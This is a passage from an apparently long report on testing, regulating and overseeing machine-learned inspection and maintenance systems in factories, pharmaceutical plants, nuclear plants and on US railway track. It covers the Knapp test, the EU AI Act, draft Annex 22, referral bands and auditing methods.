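Car makers and their suppliers already have a procedure for testing inspectors, called attribute agreement analysis. An attribute is a verdict such as pass or fail, as opposed to a measurement such as length. In a typical study, three inspectors judge 50 parts three times each, in a different order each time and without seeing their earlier verdicts. An engineer who knows the true condition of every part then checks how consistently each inspector judges the same part, and how well the inspector's verdicts match those of the other inspectors and the part's true condition. These comparisons usually use Cohen's kappa as well as percentages.

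Under limits that the industry often uses, an inspector is acceptable if she is right at least 90% of the time, misses no more than 2% of defective parts and rejects no more than 5% of sound ones.

A learned system can take part as a fourth inspector, but the engineer has to present the real part each time. A network with fixed weights gives the same photograph the same score every time, so showing it one stored photograph three times doesn't test whether it scores the part consistently. If someone takes the part out of the fixture and puts it back, the light falls slightly differently, and a score of 0.49 may become 0.52.

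The study is also too small to show that a system meets the study's own acceptance limits. If 20 of the 50 parts are defective, an inspector makes 60 decisions about them, and a single miss gives a miss rate of 1.7%, which is acceptable. But those decisions cover only 20 parts, so even if a system never misses one, the upper limit on its miss rate for other parts is 14%. The study works well for finding an inspector who disagrees with everyone or a standard that nobody understands. A plant that wants to remove inspectors from the line needs the larger test as well.

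### The Knapp test for injectable medicines

Makers of injectable medicines inspect vials for particles, such as glass splinters and fibres. Many particles are so small that an inspector will see one in a vial one day and miss it the next. The Knapp test therefore gives each vial a probability of rejection instead of a fixed label. Knapp and Kushner described the procedure in 1980, and Knapp and Abramson (1990) extended it to the main imported inspection machines then in use. An industry expert quoted in PharmTech (2021) says the acceptance criteria in the US Pharmacopeia's chapter on visual inspection are based on the Knapp test.

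Inspectors first examine every vial in a test set many times. Vials that they reject at least 70% of the time form the reject zone. Plants usually call those rejected less than 30% of the time the accept zone and the rest the grey zone. The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly. In this invented example, the inspectors and the machine each examine seven vials ten times:

| Vial | Rejections by inspectors | Rejections by machine | Zone |
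|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Reject |
| B | 9 | 10 | Reject |
| C | 8 | 9 | Reject |
| D | 7 | 6 | Reject |
| E | 5 | 8 | Grey |
| F | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| G | 0 | 1 | Accept |

A3P (2023), a pharmaceutical industry association, gives the calculation. The inspectors' reject zone efficiency is their average rejection rate for the vials in the reject zone:

(100% + 90% + 80% + 70%) / 4 = 85%

The machine's efficiency is its average for the same four vials:

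(100% + 100% + 90% + 60%) / 4 = 87.5%

The machine passes, because 87.5% is at least as high as 85%. Its result for vial E doesn't count, since inspectors disagree about that vial.

The average can hide a weakness in detecting one type of particle. If vial D is the only one containing a fibre, the machine could reject it just five times out of ten and still match the inspectors at 85%. A plant should calculate the result separately for each type of particle, using several vials of each.

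Ten inspections are also too few to assign a vial to a zone reliably. Inspectors whose true rejection rate for a vial is 60% have a 38% chance of rejecting it seven or more times out of ten. The vial then enters the reject zone with a score above their true rate, and the machine has to beat that score. With 50 inspections, the chance that they reject it at least 70% of the time falls to about 10%.

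The larger problem is that the inspectors define the reject zone. If they notice a certain hairline crack only 20% of the time, the cracked vial falls into the accept zone, and a machine that never finds the crack can still pass. A machine that finds it every time scores no better and may appear to raise false alarms. *Automated Visual Inspection*, an article on medicines manufacturing, reports that automated machines often have high false-reject rates, partly because they detect much smaller particles than people can and partly because of air bubbles. To tell which rejections are correct, the plant has to know each vial's true condition. It can add vials that it has deliberately contaminated or cracked, and set a separate limit on rejecting clean ones.

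### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. An industrial system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water.

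Ordinary quality control falls outside these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that a system a plant uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Calling a system "quality control" isn't enough to exempt it, however. It is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It is also one if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its supplier intended. Applied to typical cases, the rules probably give these results:

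| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that rejects scratched housings | No | Quality control without a safety purpose |
| Monitor that schedules pump repairs to save money | No | Performance optimisation |
| Monitor that stops a power-plant pump to protect people | Probably | Safety component in electricity supply |
| Camera that checks circuit boards for lift brakes | Disputable | A miss could endanger passengers, but the camera is not part of the lift |
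| Software that uses inspection results to rate inspectors | Probably | Annex III also covers the evaluation of workers |

A plant may need legal advice on a case like the lift camera. The definition of a safety component covers components of a product or of an AI system, which may exclude the camera because it stays in the factory when the lift leaves. But under the amended Act, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety also qualify as safety components, without that limit.

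The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, but it doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method. Suppliers must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, and disregard, override or stop it. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the supplier specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

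These duties don't apply yet, because technical standards were late and the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Except for systems intended for public authorities, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A plant that expects to retrain its model every year should ask the supplier in writing which changes would end this exemption.

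Every company that uses AI in its work, including for the scratched housings, already has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. It doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Machinery and aviation

Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will contain the requirements instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains the change and gives examples of AI that affects the safety of a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. A camera that stops a press when a hand enters it would belong in this group, but one that checks stamped parts for burrs normally would not.

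The European Commission must write AI requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act's. For the regulation's first year and a half, manufacturers will therefore work with its general safety requirements, and may use standards written for the AI Act once these exist. EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law, but says the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

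Aviation works in a similar way. The European Parliament and Council amended seven articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation to make the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Existing aviation authorities stay in charge of approval. The amendments don't make a camera in an aircraft factory a safety component, but a manufacturer still has to convince its authority that a new inspection method finds the defects the old one found.

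### Draft rules for medicines

Annex 22 would be much more specific than the AI Act about inspection, since it covers models with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It was still a draft in autumn 2026. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on it between July and October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency had expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but the minutes of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date (EMA, 2026).

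The draft's central requirement is that the acceptance criteria be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its inspectors detect defects before it can qualify a camera system. That requirement may still set a low standard. If inspectors catch 80% of defective vials, a system that catches 14 out of 14 in a test is better than the inspectors at 95% confidence, but it could still miss nearly one defect in five.

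The PIC/S draft would require manufacturers to record which features contributed to each decision during testing, using SHAP, heatmaps or similar methods where applicable. Someone would then have to review whether these features are relevant before the plant approves the test results. This review is part of qualification, and the draft doesn't require plants to show heatmaps to inspectors on the line. It also doesn't require a test of whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model, so a careful plant would add one.

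The draft also advises manufacturers to consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a verdict when its confidence is very low, which creates a referral band.

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to describe that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor their training and consistency as it would in any manual process. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, considers this the harder option because most teams have more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

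Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of incidents in production. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. The team noticed only after comparing several months of results that the tool never rated an incident at one site as high risk, though some should have been. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", which seldom appeared in reports from a packaging site. Bhandari doesn't give numbers, but the case shows why approving individual outputs can't replace testing the tool on data from each site.

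Under the draft, the manufacturer would have to decide whether to test again after any change to the model, the system or the process, and justify a decision not to. This includes changes to the physical objects the model examines, so a new supplier of glass vials could trigger a new test even if the software is unchanged. The draft excludes models that keep learning during use, as well as large language models and others that may give different outputs for identical inputs. This exclusion may change, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing it after companies expressed support for generative AI in the consultation.

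American regulators have been stricter about human review in at least one case. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration wrote to a drug maker that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter concerned AI that the company had used to write specifications and procedures, not inspection cameras. If the agency applied the same requirement to a machine that inspects thousands of vials an hour, the machine would save almost no labour. The article notes that the agency has not made clear how much review is enough, or whether a well-tested system needs less.

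### Whether good results are enough

Industry has long qualified inspection by its results. Inspectors don't have to explain how they recognise a particle, and the Knapp test works the same way for people and machines. On this view, catching 299 out of 299 representative defects is enough to qualify a system, and an explanation adds only an account that may be false. The argument is strong where defects are plentiful and production is stable. Judging by results also protects the plant from approving a weak system because its heatmaps look sensible, since a network can focus on the right joint and still misjudge it.

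The test result is reliable only if the samples are representative, however, and staff can't always know whether they are. If the network has learned to recognise a fixture's clamp, and all the defective test boards also came from that fixture, the system will catch all 299. A larger sample from the same fixture would only make staff more confident in the result. A heatmap that accurately shows which parts of the image the network relied on would reveal the problem in minutes.

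In maintenance, the test usually includes few failures. A pump monitor that has detected 12 failures out of 12 may still miss up to 22% of failures. If engineers can also show that its response follows the bearing's fault frequency when the shaft speed changes, they have grounds to expect that it will work on similar pumps and in conditions the 12 failures didn't cover. The technical justification in nuclear inspection serves the same purpose. Such evidence doesn't reduce the 22%, which comes from the count alone.

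Performance tests should therefore be compulsory for every system, and engineers should also examine the model's reasons whenever the test data are few or come from a narrow source. If those reasons look suspicious, for example because the heatmap highlights the clamp, the engineers can test the system on defective boards from other fixtures before rejecting it. If the system catches those defects too, relying on the clamp was probably harmless. Otherwise, the engineers have found the fault before it affects a customer.

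## Settling who decides

A qualification test measures how often a system is right. The plant still has to settle who acts on the system's output and who makes the final decision when a specialist disagrees with it. Managers and specialists who agree about a system's accuracy can still disagree about this, because the answer determines how many inspectors the plant needs and who takes the blame for a bad board.

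### Four ways to divide the authority

The system can advise while a specialist makes every decision. This arrangement suits pump repairs, which are few, expensive and dependent on facts that no sensor records. A technician can reasonably spend an hour checking a job that costs $1,000. Circuit boards are a poor fit, because an inspector who takes ten seconds a board would need almost 28 hours to look at a day's 10,000. In the Siemens experiment, workers who saw only the score also did worse than the system alone. Advice can also become a decision without anyone intending it. If a technician has to write a justification whenever she rejects the advice, but not when she follows it, the system has most of the authority even though she is still responsible for the decision.

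The system can also act first and let a person overrule it afterwards. This makes sense when waiting would do more harm than a wrong action. If a pump's bearing temperature jumps, the monitor has to stop the pump before a technician can get there, but she can restart it once she has checked it. The rules for overruling can depend on what the system decided. A factory might let any inspector reject a board that the camera passed, but require an X-ray before she releases one that it rejected. This gives some protection to managers who worry about inconsistent inspectors, and inspectors can still stop a bad board.

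On very fast lines with cheap products, the system may decide alone while engineers audit a sample of its results. The audit has to be large to be useful. At a single threshold of 0.5, the camera passes 9,710 boards a day, of which 10 are defective. An engineer who X-rays 200 of the passed boards at random each day will find a defective one about every five days. If the number of misses doubled, she would find one every two or three days, and would need weeks to be sure of the change.

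Finally, the system can decide the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to a person. This gives the plant most of the labour saving and keeps inspectors for the boards that most need their judgement, as long as most of the system's mistakes are among the cases it scores as uncertain. The EU AI Act also limits the choice for high-risk systems, because the people overseeing them must be able to override or stop them.

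### A referral band on the circuit-board line

Suppose the camera passes boards that score below 0.2, rejects those above 0.65 and refers the rest to an inspector. Of the day's 10,000 boards, 100 are defective. The camera rejects 80 of these and passes two. The other 18 are among the 400 boards in the referral band. The number of defective boards that escape to customers is

escapes = defects passed by the camera + (1 − c) × defects referred

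where c is the share of referred defects that the inspector catches. If c is 85%, she misses about 2.7 of the 18, so about 4.7 defective boards escape in all. At ten seconds a board, she works for 4,000 seconds, or about 1.1 hours.

Moving the two limits changes the results. The table assumes that she still catches 85% of the defects she sees:

| Pass below | Reject above | Boards referred | Defects among them | Inspector's time | Escapes | Sound boards the camera rejects |
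|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None | 10 | 200 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 220 | 15 | 37 minutes | 7.3 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 400 | 18 | 1.1 hours | 4.7 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1,500 | 19 | 4.2 hours | 3.9 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 460 | 28 | 1.3 hours | 6.2 | 30 |

Lowering the bottom limit from 0.35 to 0.2 adds half an hour of work and prevents about 2.6 escapes, or 12 minutes for each. Lowering it again to 0.1 adds another three hours and prevents less than one more escape. A manager who knows what an escape costs can use these figures to choose the limit.

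Raising the upper limit from 0.65 to 0.8 spares up to 50 sound boards a day from automatic rejection, but it also sends the inspector ten obvious defects that the camera would have caught, and she misses an average of 1.5 of them. If a scrapped board costs $50, the change saves up to $2,500 a day, so it pays unless a missed defect costs more than about $1,650.

The 85% figure is the most doubtful. Boards are in the band because they resemble both good and bad ones, and an inspector may also find them hard to judge. If she catches only 60% of the 18 defects, 9.2 defective boards escape, which is hardly better than using a single threshold and no inspector. If she catches less than about 56%, the result is worse than with the threshold alone. The plant should therefore measure her detection rate on referred boards rather than borrow the figure from ordinary inspection.

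Her work is worth even less if she follows the score. If she sees the scores, rejects everything above 0.5 and passes the rest, she catches ten of the 18 defective boards and misses the other eight. With the two that the camera passed, that makes ten escapes, and 200 sound boards are rejected, as in the first row of the table. The factory pays for more than an hour of inspection a day and gets the same result as a single threshold would give, although its records show that a person reviewed every doubtful board.

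A simple precaution is to hide the score until the inspector has entered her verdict. She already knows the board is doubtful because she is looking at it.

No setting of the band helps much with defects that the camera passes with high confidence. If a new supplier's component cracks in a way the training data didn't include, the cracked boards may all score 0.05 and never reach her. The factory can add a few randomly chosen boards from the clear cases to her queue, without marking them, so that she has some chance of seeing the new crack.

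The same idea works for the pump. The monitor could create a work order automatically when it estimates less than two weeks of remaining life, request a meter reading from a technician when the estimate is between two and eight weeks, and do nothing above eight weeks.

### Operators who kept control of the process

In the EXPLAIN project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, 15 partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight industrial use cases. Most were in process industries, which continuously produce goods such as metals, pulp and electricity. Companies hoped for higher output and less waste. Control-room operators wanted a stable process, and needed to know the reasons for a model's forecast before they changed a setting and risked disrupting production.

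The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends leaving decisions to operators, with predictions adding to their judgement rather than replacing it. One reason is that simulations can't fully capture outside disturbances or a process's natural variation, so operators can't fully trust the adjustments a simulated model prescribes. Another is that operators may be unable to try the advice and quickly reverse it. In a pulp digester, which cooks wood into pulp, a change may take several hours to show any effect.

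The engineering firm ABB designed a dashboard for flotation at Boliden, a Swedish mining company. In flotation, valuable minerals stick to bubbles and rise to the surface. The dashboard showed the forecast with an uncertainty band, current sensor trends, a choice of models and similar past situations. Operators found the sensor trends more useful than the list of models, though they liked being able to compare predictions. Some had trouble with the uncertainty band, and the display of past situations was confusing because it drew old trends over current data.

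Some of them thought a machine-learned system could outperform their own judgement because it took in more data. The EXPLAIN Project concludes that trust depends on explanations, but also on whether people can control the system and whether it remains useful in their daily work.

An operator can ignore a forecast at once, but retraining a complex model after she reports a mistake can take hours or days, so she may see the same wrong forecast again before her shift ends. Plants therefore need to tell operators which buttons change today's decision and which only send a comment to the developers.

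The reported results are mostly about adoption. According to ITEA, four prototypes reached at least technology readiness level 6, which roughly means they were demonstrated in a relevant environment. Viking Analytics now sells a vibration-monitoring tool, and the Dutch electronics company Prodrive uses an inspection tool that lets staff without machine-learning expertise set up a camera system. ITEA reports that Prodrive saved time and money but gives no figures.

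### Three models and one engineer at a nuclear plant

Nuclear operators have a strong financial reason to automate maintenance, because their staff inspect and service equipment on fixed schedules whatever its condition. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, worked with the utility PSEG on software for the pumps that bring cooling water to a plant's condensers. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting software, VIPER, which gives a diagnosis and leaves the maintenance decision to an engineer.

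The pumps at PSEG's Salem plant draw river water full of grass, debris and marine life, so fouling is common. Other faults are rare, and some happened only once between 2009 and 2020. VIPER runs three machine-learned models, and each casts one vote for the condition of the pump. In four test cases, the majority was right three times:

| True condition | Models that were right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
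| Healthy | 3 of 3 | Right |
| Fouling | 3 of 3 | Right |
| Damaged diffuser | 2 of 3 | Right |
| Fouling | 1 of 3 | Wrong |

Letting the most confident model choose would have given the right answer all four times. Walker and colleagues attribute this mainly to one of the three models, a neural network, which was both accurate and confident in these cases. Four cases are far too few for choosing a voting rule, but they suggest that split votes could help identify cases for an engineer to review. If the software had referred every split vote to an engineer, she would have received the two difficult cases and none of the easy ones. A unanimous vote could still be wrong, since all three models learned from the same pumps.

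In the case of the damaged diffuser, two models made the correct diagnosis for different reasons. One relied most on the temperature of a motor bearing. The other's most important input was the temperature difference across the condenser, which counted against the diagnosis. An engineer who expected one clear reason would have found this puzzling. VIPER also shows where each reading falls in the pump's history, so she could at least confirm that the temperature difference was abnormally high.

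That historical context was the users' idea. After trying an early version, they asked for a diagnosis that followed their own way of working, and the researchers added it. At a later event, the researchers showed VIPER to PSEG staff for a few minutes each and asked for comments. Of the 22 who answered a question about whether it showed unnecessary information, 17 said it did not. Many wanted more information, such as vibration readings or an estimate of the time to failure.

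Some of the staff also suggested building trust by having users reach their own conclusion from the readings before seeing the model's diagnosis. If the two kept agreeing, they thought, users would come to trust the model. The same order would stop the circuit-board inspector from copying the score, and it leaves a record of how often the user and the model were each right. The researchers had not yet tested whether seeing the diagnosis helps with decisions, which they call an open empirical question.

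The staff also worried about losing their jobs, and three made remarks to the effect that AI was "coming to replace me". Walker and colleagues identify a related loss for the plant. A technician who walks past the pumps to take readings may notice an unrelated leaking pipe, which could go unnoticed if sensors take the readings instead. They also warn that people are poorly suited to watching automation, because their attention declines after about ten minutes.

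### When planners and engineers would use the reasons

Maintenance planners at mines have a similar say over predictions, since they approve work orders, order parts and find space in the workshop. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, asked nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada to try a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS) for underground vehicles. Mines already have such systems but use them mostly as databases, and one mine in Québec had built three tools to do what its system didn't.

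The experts were willing to rely on predictions of failure only if the software gave suitable explanations. They preferred graphs that covered the full range of the data behind a prediction. This preference is reasonable, because someone deciding whether a loader can wait two weeks for a part can use a complete graph to judge whether the trend is real. Robatto Simard and colleagues also recommend choosing algorithms that can give causal reasons.

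The study measured reliance by asking ten questions about what people intended to do. None of the nine participants had to leave a vehicle running underground based on a prototype's estimate that it was safe. The prototype also left out some parts of maintenance planning, so the participants' condition is best treated as a minimum. A planner might want explanations and still refuse to rely on predictions after a few false alarms.

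The best evidence that specialists can use explanations to improve production comes from chip-making. In *Using Explainable AI to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel worked with a maker of high-power semiconductors. They trained a model to predict yield, the share of chips that work, and used Shapley values to find which production processes mattered most to the prediction. These results guided the choice of process changes, which the team then tested in a field experiment. Yield loss fell by 21.7% compared with the average in their sample, so if 10% of chips had failed before, about 7.8% would fail afterwards.

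The experiment was essential because it tested a statistical hint by making a change whose effect the factory could count. It doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the explanations, since engineers who examined the same processes for another reason might also have improved them. The model gave the engineers a better list of things to try without taking any decisions away from anyone.

### The dispute over inspecting American railway track

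American railroad companies wanted automated measurements to replace part of the inspectors' work, and the track workers' union opposed this. Most of the dispute is about automation without machine learning. A track geometry measurement system uses sensors on a train or rail car to record the distance between the rails and their height and alignment. Comparing these readings with the numerical limits in federal safety rules requires no learned model. Railroads may also submit data from vision systems, which are more likely to use learned models, but their permission to inspect less often depends on the geometry measurements.

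On most busy track, inspectors had to make a visual inspection twice a week. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked for permission to reduce this to twice a month, with a geometry measurement every month. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates railway safety, granted part of the request on 5 December 2025:

| Issue | What the railroads asked for | What the regulator allowed |
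|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Deadline for dealing with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours after notification |
| Deadline for a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Too many defects | Two months to improve before visual inspections increase again | Two visual inspections a week from the next inspection week |

A trained person must review the measurements, and staff must verify every defect on the track. A reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it to be an error. People therefore still check the system's alarms, but they have fewer chances to find defects it misses.

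#### Why both sides could cite good figures

The railroads' strongest argument is that geometry measurements find problems too small for an inspector to see. FreightWaves' opinion column *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* quotes an industry spokesman who said that automated inspection had reduced geometry defects by 90% in some cases. The union for track inspection and maintenance workers claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human inspector, according to a union publication quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both figures come from interested parties, but both could be true because the first covers only geometry defects, while the second covers every kind of defect.

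A short calculation shows what each side stands to gain or lose. If defects appear at random times, the average wait until someone finds one is

wait = T × (1/p − 1/2)

where T is the time between inspections and p is the chance that an inspection finds the defect. Take a visible problem such as a broken fastener, with an invented p of 0.8. With two visual inspections a week, it waits 2.6 days on average. With one a week it waits 5.3 days, and with two a month about 11. But if a geometry defect is so slight that inspectors find it only once in 50 visits, it waits almost six months even when they come twice a week. A monthly measurement that always detects it reduces the wait to about 15 days.

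Cutting visual inspections therefore makes the track worse for one group of defects, while adding measurements makes it better for another. Whether this exchange is safe depends on how many dangerous defects are in each group. The union proposes adding measurements without cutting inspections, which avoids the exchange but is the most expensive option for the railroads.

#### How the decision came about

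From 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration let large railroads test combinations of measurement and reduced inspection, and a working group of its advisory committee met 11 times to discuss the results. The agency concluded from the tests that the measurements could improve safety. But several railroads had never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their data couldn't show what would happen if they did. The working group found no way to reach consensus, and the committee's task ended in March 2024.

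The U.S. government's position on automated track inspection changed with the administration. Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* reports that the agency had turned down requests from three railroads to expand their programmes, and in 2024 proposed a rule to ensure that automated inspection would not eliminate jobs. Under the new administration, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presented the five-year waiver as a chance to show how the technology can assist inspectors. Senators who objected to the railroads' request also supported the technology, but in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) they warned against letting railroads become "overly reliant on technology".

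The union claims credit for the limits. In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025), its president thanks members for sending the regulator photographs and reports of defects, and denies that the union opposes geometry measurement. The regulator's letter gives other reasons too. Weekly inspection had been the most common arrangement in the tests, and the railroad BNSF had already met the stricter deadlines under an earlier waiver. Still, inspection frequency and the deadlines for defects were the two main concerns in the public comments, and the regulator tightened both.

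#### Limits that restore the old inspections

A railroad keeps the reduced schedule only while it finds no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles tested. A defect is serious if it would require lowering the track's speed class by two or more levels. Railroads calculate these rates for groups of lines. One serious defect in a group of 500 miles gives a rate of 0.2, so the group immediately returns to two visual inspections a week. A group needs at least 1,000 miles to stay within the limit with one serious defect. But if a large group exceeds the limit, all of its lines lose the reduced schedule at once.

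In its decision, the regulator also prohibits railroads from lowering the speed limit just before a measurement and raising it again afterwards without repairing anything, which it calls attempted data manipulation. Faster track has stricter standards, so a lower speed limit reduces the number of defects counted.

By late October 2026, the new arrangement had produced little evidence about the effects of inspecting less, at least in one closely watched area. The Altoona Mirror reported that the waiver had covered Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since 2 August, but that the railroad had not reduced visual inspections in the region. Two of the line's four derailments that year happened after that date. Because inspectors were coming as often as before, those derailments aren't evidence against reducing inspections, nor would a good safety record there support the railroads.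 The regulator says that data from a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

### Which conflicts explanations can settle

Explanations were useful at the mines and the chip factory because specialists wanted help with their decisions and could accept it without giving up the authority to make them. The planner wanted to see whether a trend was real, and the process engineer wanted to know where to look.

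An explanation method would not have settled the railway dispute. Nobody asked how a sensor had arrived at a reading, because a worker can measure the distance between the rails by hand. The union objected that the sensors don't measure most kinds of defect, and more geometry data couldn't resolve that objection. A factory manager can make the same mistake by showing inspectors excellent results for solder joints after they have said that the camera overlooks loose connectors. Only a test on loose connectors would address their objection.

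Employers and staff need to bargain over jobs, however good the evidence is. The staff who spoke to the nuclear researchers suggested presenting VIPER as a tool and explaining more clearly how much time it saves. That may reassure an overworked engineer, but a technician who fears for her job could take "time savings" as confirmation of that fear. A promise about staffing would address her worry directly. The railway decision doesn't contain one, because its conditions protect a minimum number of inspections but not the number of inspectors.

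A plant can still copy the decision's most useful feature: the old arrangement returns automatically when results get worse. Managers and inspectors could agree that the camera decides clear cases for a year, and that full inspection resumes in any week after it misses more than a fixed number of known defective boards. Neither side then has to trust the other's judgement of what went wrong. But full inspection can't resume if the inspectors have left. Checking 10,000 boards at ten seconds each takes four people working seven hours a day, so the plant has to keep them available, perhaps in other jobs, until it is sure it won't need them.

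### Failures that nobody writes up

Published cases probably make these agreements look easier than they are, because suppliers and funding bodies have good reasons to describe systems that work, and a factory is unlikely to tell its competitors about one it switched off. The EXPLAIN project had eight use cases. ITEA, which gave the project an award, reports on four advanced prototypes but not on how the remaining work turned out.

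Arrangements also end without a dramatic failure. Two commuter railroads, New Jersey Transit and Philadelphia's SEPTA, had inspected track once a week under older waivers and supplemented those inspections with staffed geometry cars. Both waivers expired in 2022, and more than three years later the Federal Railroad Administration had not decided whether to renew them. At the mines, staff had moved their analysis and decisions to other tools without anyone removing the maintenance software.

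A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for its best references and also for customers who stopped using the system or returned decisions to people. If the supplier can name such a customer, it is worth visiting the inspectors and technicians there to ask what they did with the alarms in the last month before someone turned the system off.

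## Keeping the system checkable in use

Once a system is in production, acting on its outputs often hides whether they were right. A crew that changes a bearing after an alarm never finds out how long the old one would have run. If the plant crushes every rejected board, it can't check later which ones were good.

*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) notes that maintenance removes future failures from the record and changes how the equipment wears afterwards. *Predictive maintenance on event logs* (2020) tests a model on a fleet of cash machines. It counts only the first alert before each failure because, in real use, a technician would have responded to that alert and changed the machine. This makes a test on old records fairer, but a plant still has to collect the missing outcomes itself.

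### Finding out whether the alarms were right

Suppose maintenance crews act on 50 alarms and replace a bearing each time. They cut open 38 of the old bearings, find damage in 20, and throw the other 12 away without inspecting them. If all 12 were sound, the monitor's precision was 20/50, or 40%. If all 12 were damaged, it was 32/50, or 64%. Dividing 20 by 38 gives 53%, but that is a fair estimate only if the 12 were like the others, and crews may have chosen to inspect the bearings that looked worst.

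The costs determine whether this range matters. Under the break-even rule, even 40% precision is enough if a repair costs a tenth as much as a breakdown. If a repair costs half as much, precision has to exceed 50%, so the plant can't tell whether the monitor saves money. Cutting open the last 12 bearings would settle the precision and cost $1,920, at two hours each and $80 an hour. A plant that can't examine every part should pick a random sample before anyone has seen the parts.

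Damage on a replaced part doesn't prove the part was about to fail, since a bearing with one faint pit might have run for years. Technicians can grade the damage, but the only direct test is to leave the part running. Where a failure would harm nobody and cost little, as with a ventilation fan that has a spare beside it, the plant can delay the repair for a random half of the alarms. Every week, a technician measures the vibration of the fans left running and stops any that reach the limit. The plant pays for the extra measurements and an occasional broken fan.

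Examining parts after alarms doesn't reveal faults the monitor missed. A breakdown without an alarm is an obvious miss, but a crew that replaces a cracked bearing on schedule may not notice the crack. Crews should therefore also open some of the bearings they replace when the monitor has raised no alarm.

Many alarms lead to an inspection but no repair. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) draws on company documents and four interviews to describe a predictive-maintenance project in a German carmaker's chassis division. One of the main problems was frequent false warnings, each of which required a time-consuming inspection by the operator. If the operator records what she finds, these inspections also provide outcomes for checking the system, with little extra work.

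### Auditing the boards

On the circuit-board line, the camera rejects 290 boards a day at a threshold of 0.5. An engineer can measure its precision by X-raying a random sample of 30 rejected boards each day before they reach the crusher. After 20 days, the 600 sampled boards give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

Misses are harder to find because only 10 of the 9,710 passed boards are defective, but most of them have scores not far below the threshold. An engineer who X-rays 200 passed boards a day can find far more misses by taking most of them from this group:

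| Score | Boards passed in a day | Defective | X-rayed if chosen purely at random | X-rayed if weighted towards doubtful boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 270 | 8 | 6 | 170 |
| Below 0.2 | 9,440 | 2 | 194 | 30 |
| Misses found in a day | | | 0.2 | 5 |

She then has to correct for the uneven sample by counting each defective board from the first group as 1.6 boards (270/170) and each one from the second as about 315 (9,440/30). Without this correction, she would conclude that 2.5% of passed boards are defective, when the true figure is 0.1%.

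The 30 boards with low scores are the part of the audit that can reveal a new defect that the camera passes with confidence, even though they will contain a miss only about once in 157 days. If 5% of boards had such a defect, one or two would probably be in the first day's sample.

The plant can also test the camera by mixing known defective boards into production, as it did to measure its inspectors. Ten of these boards give ten results on defects, while 200 random boards usually include no defective ones. However, the known defective boards test only the defects someone thought of, and the plant needs a list of their serial numbers to make sure none reaches a customer. For the pump, an engineer can replay a recording of a cracked bearing through the software. This tests the model but not the sensor, so she should also tap the bearing housing to check that the sensor responds.

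### How a good system becomes a bad one

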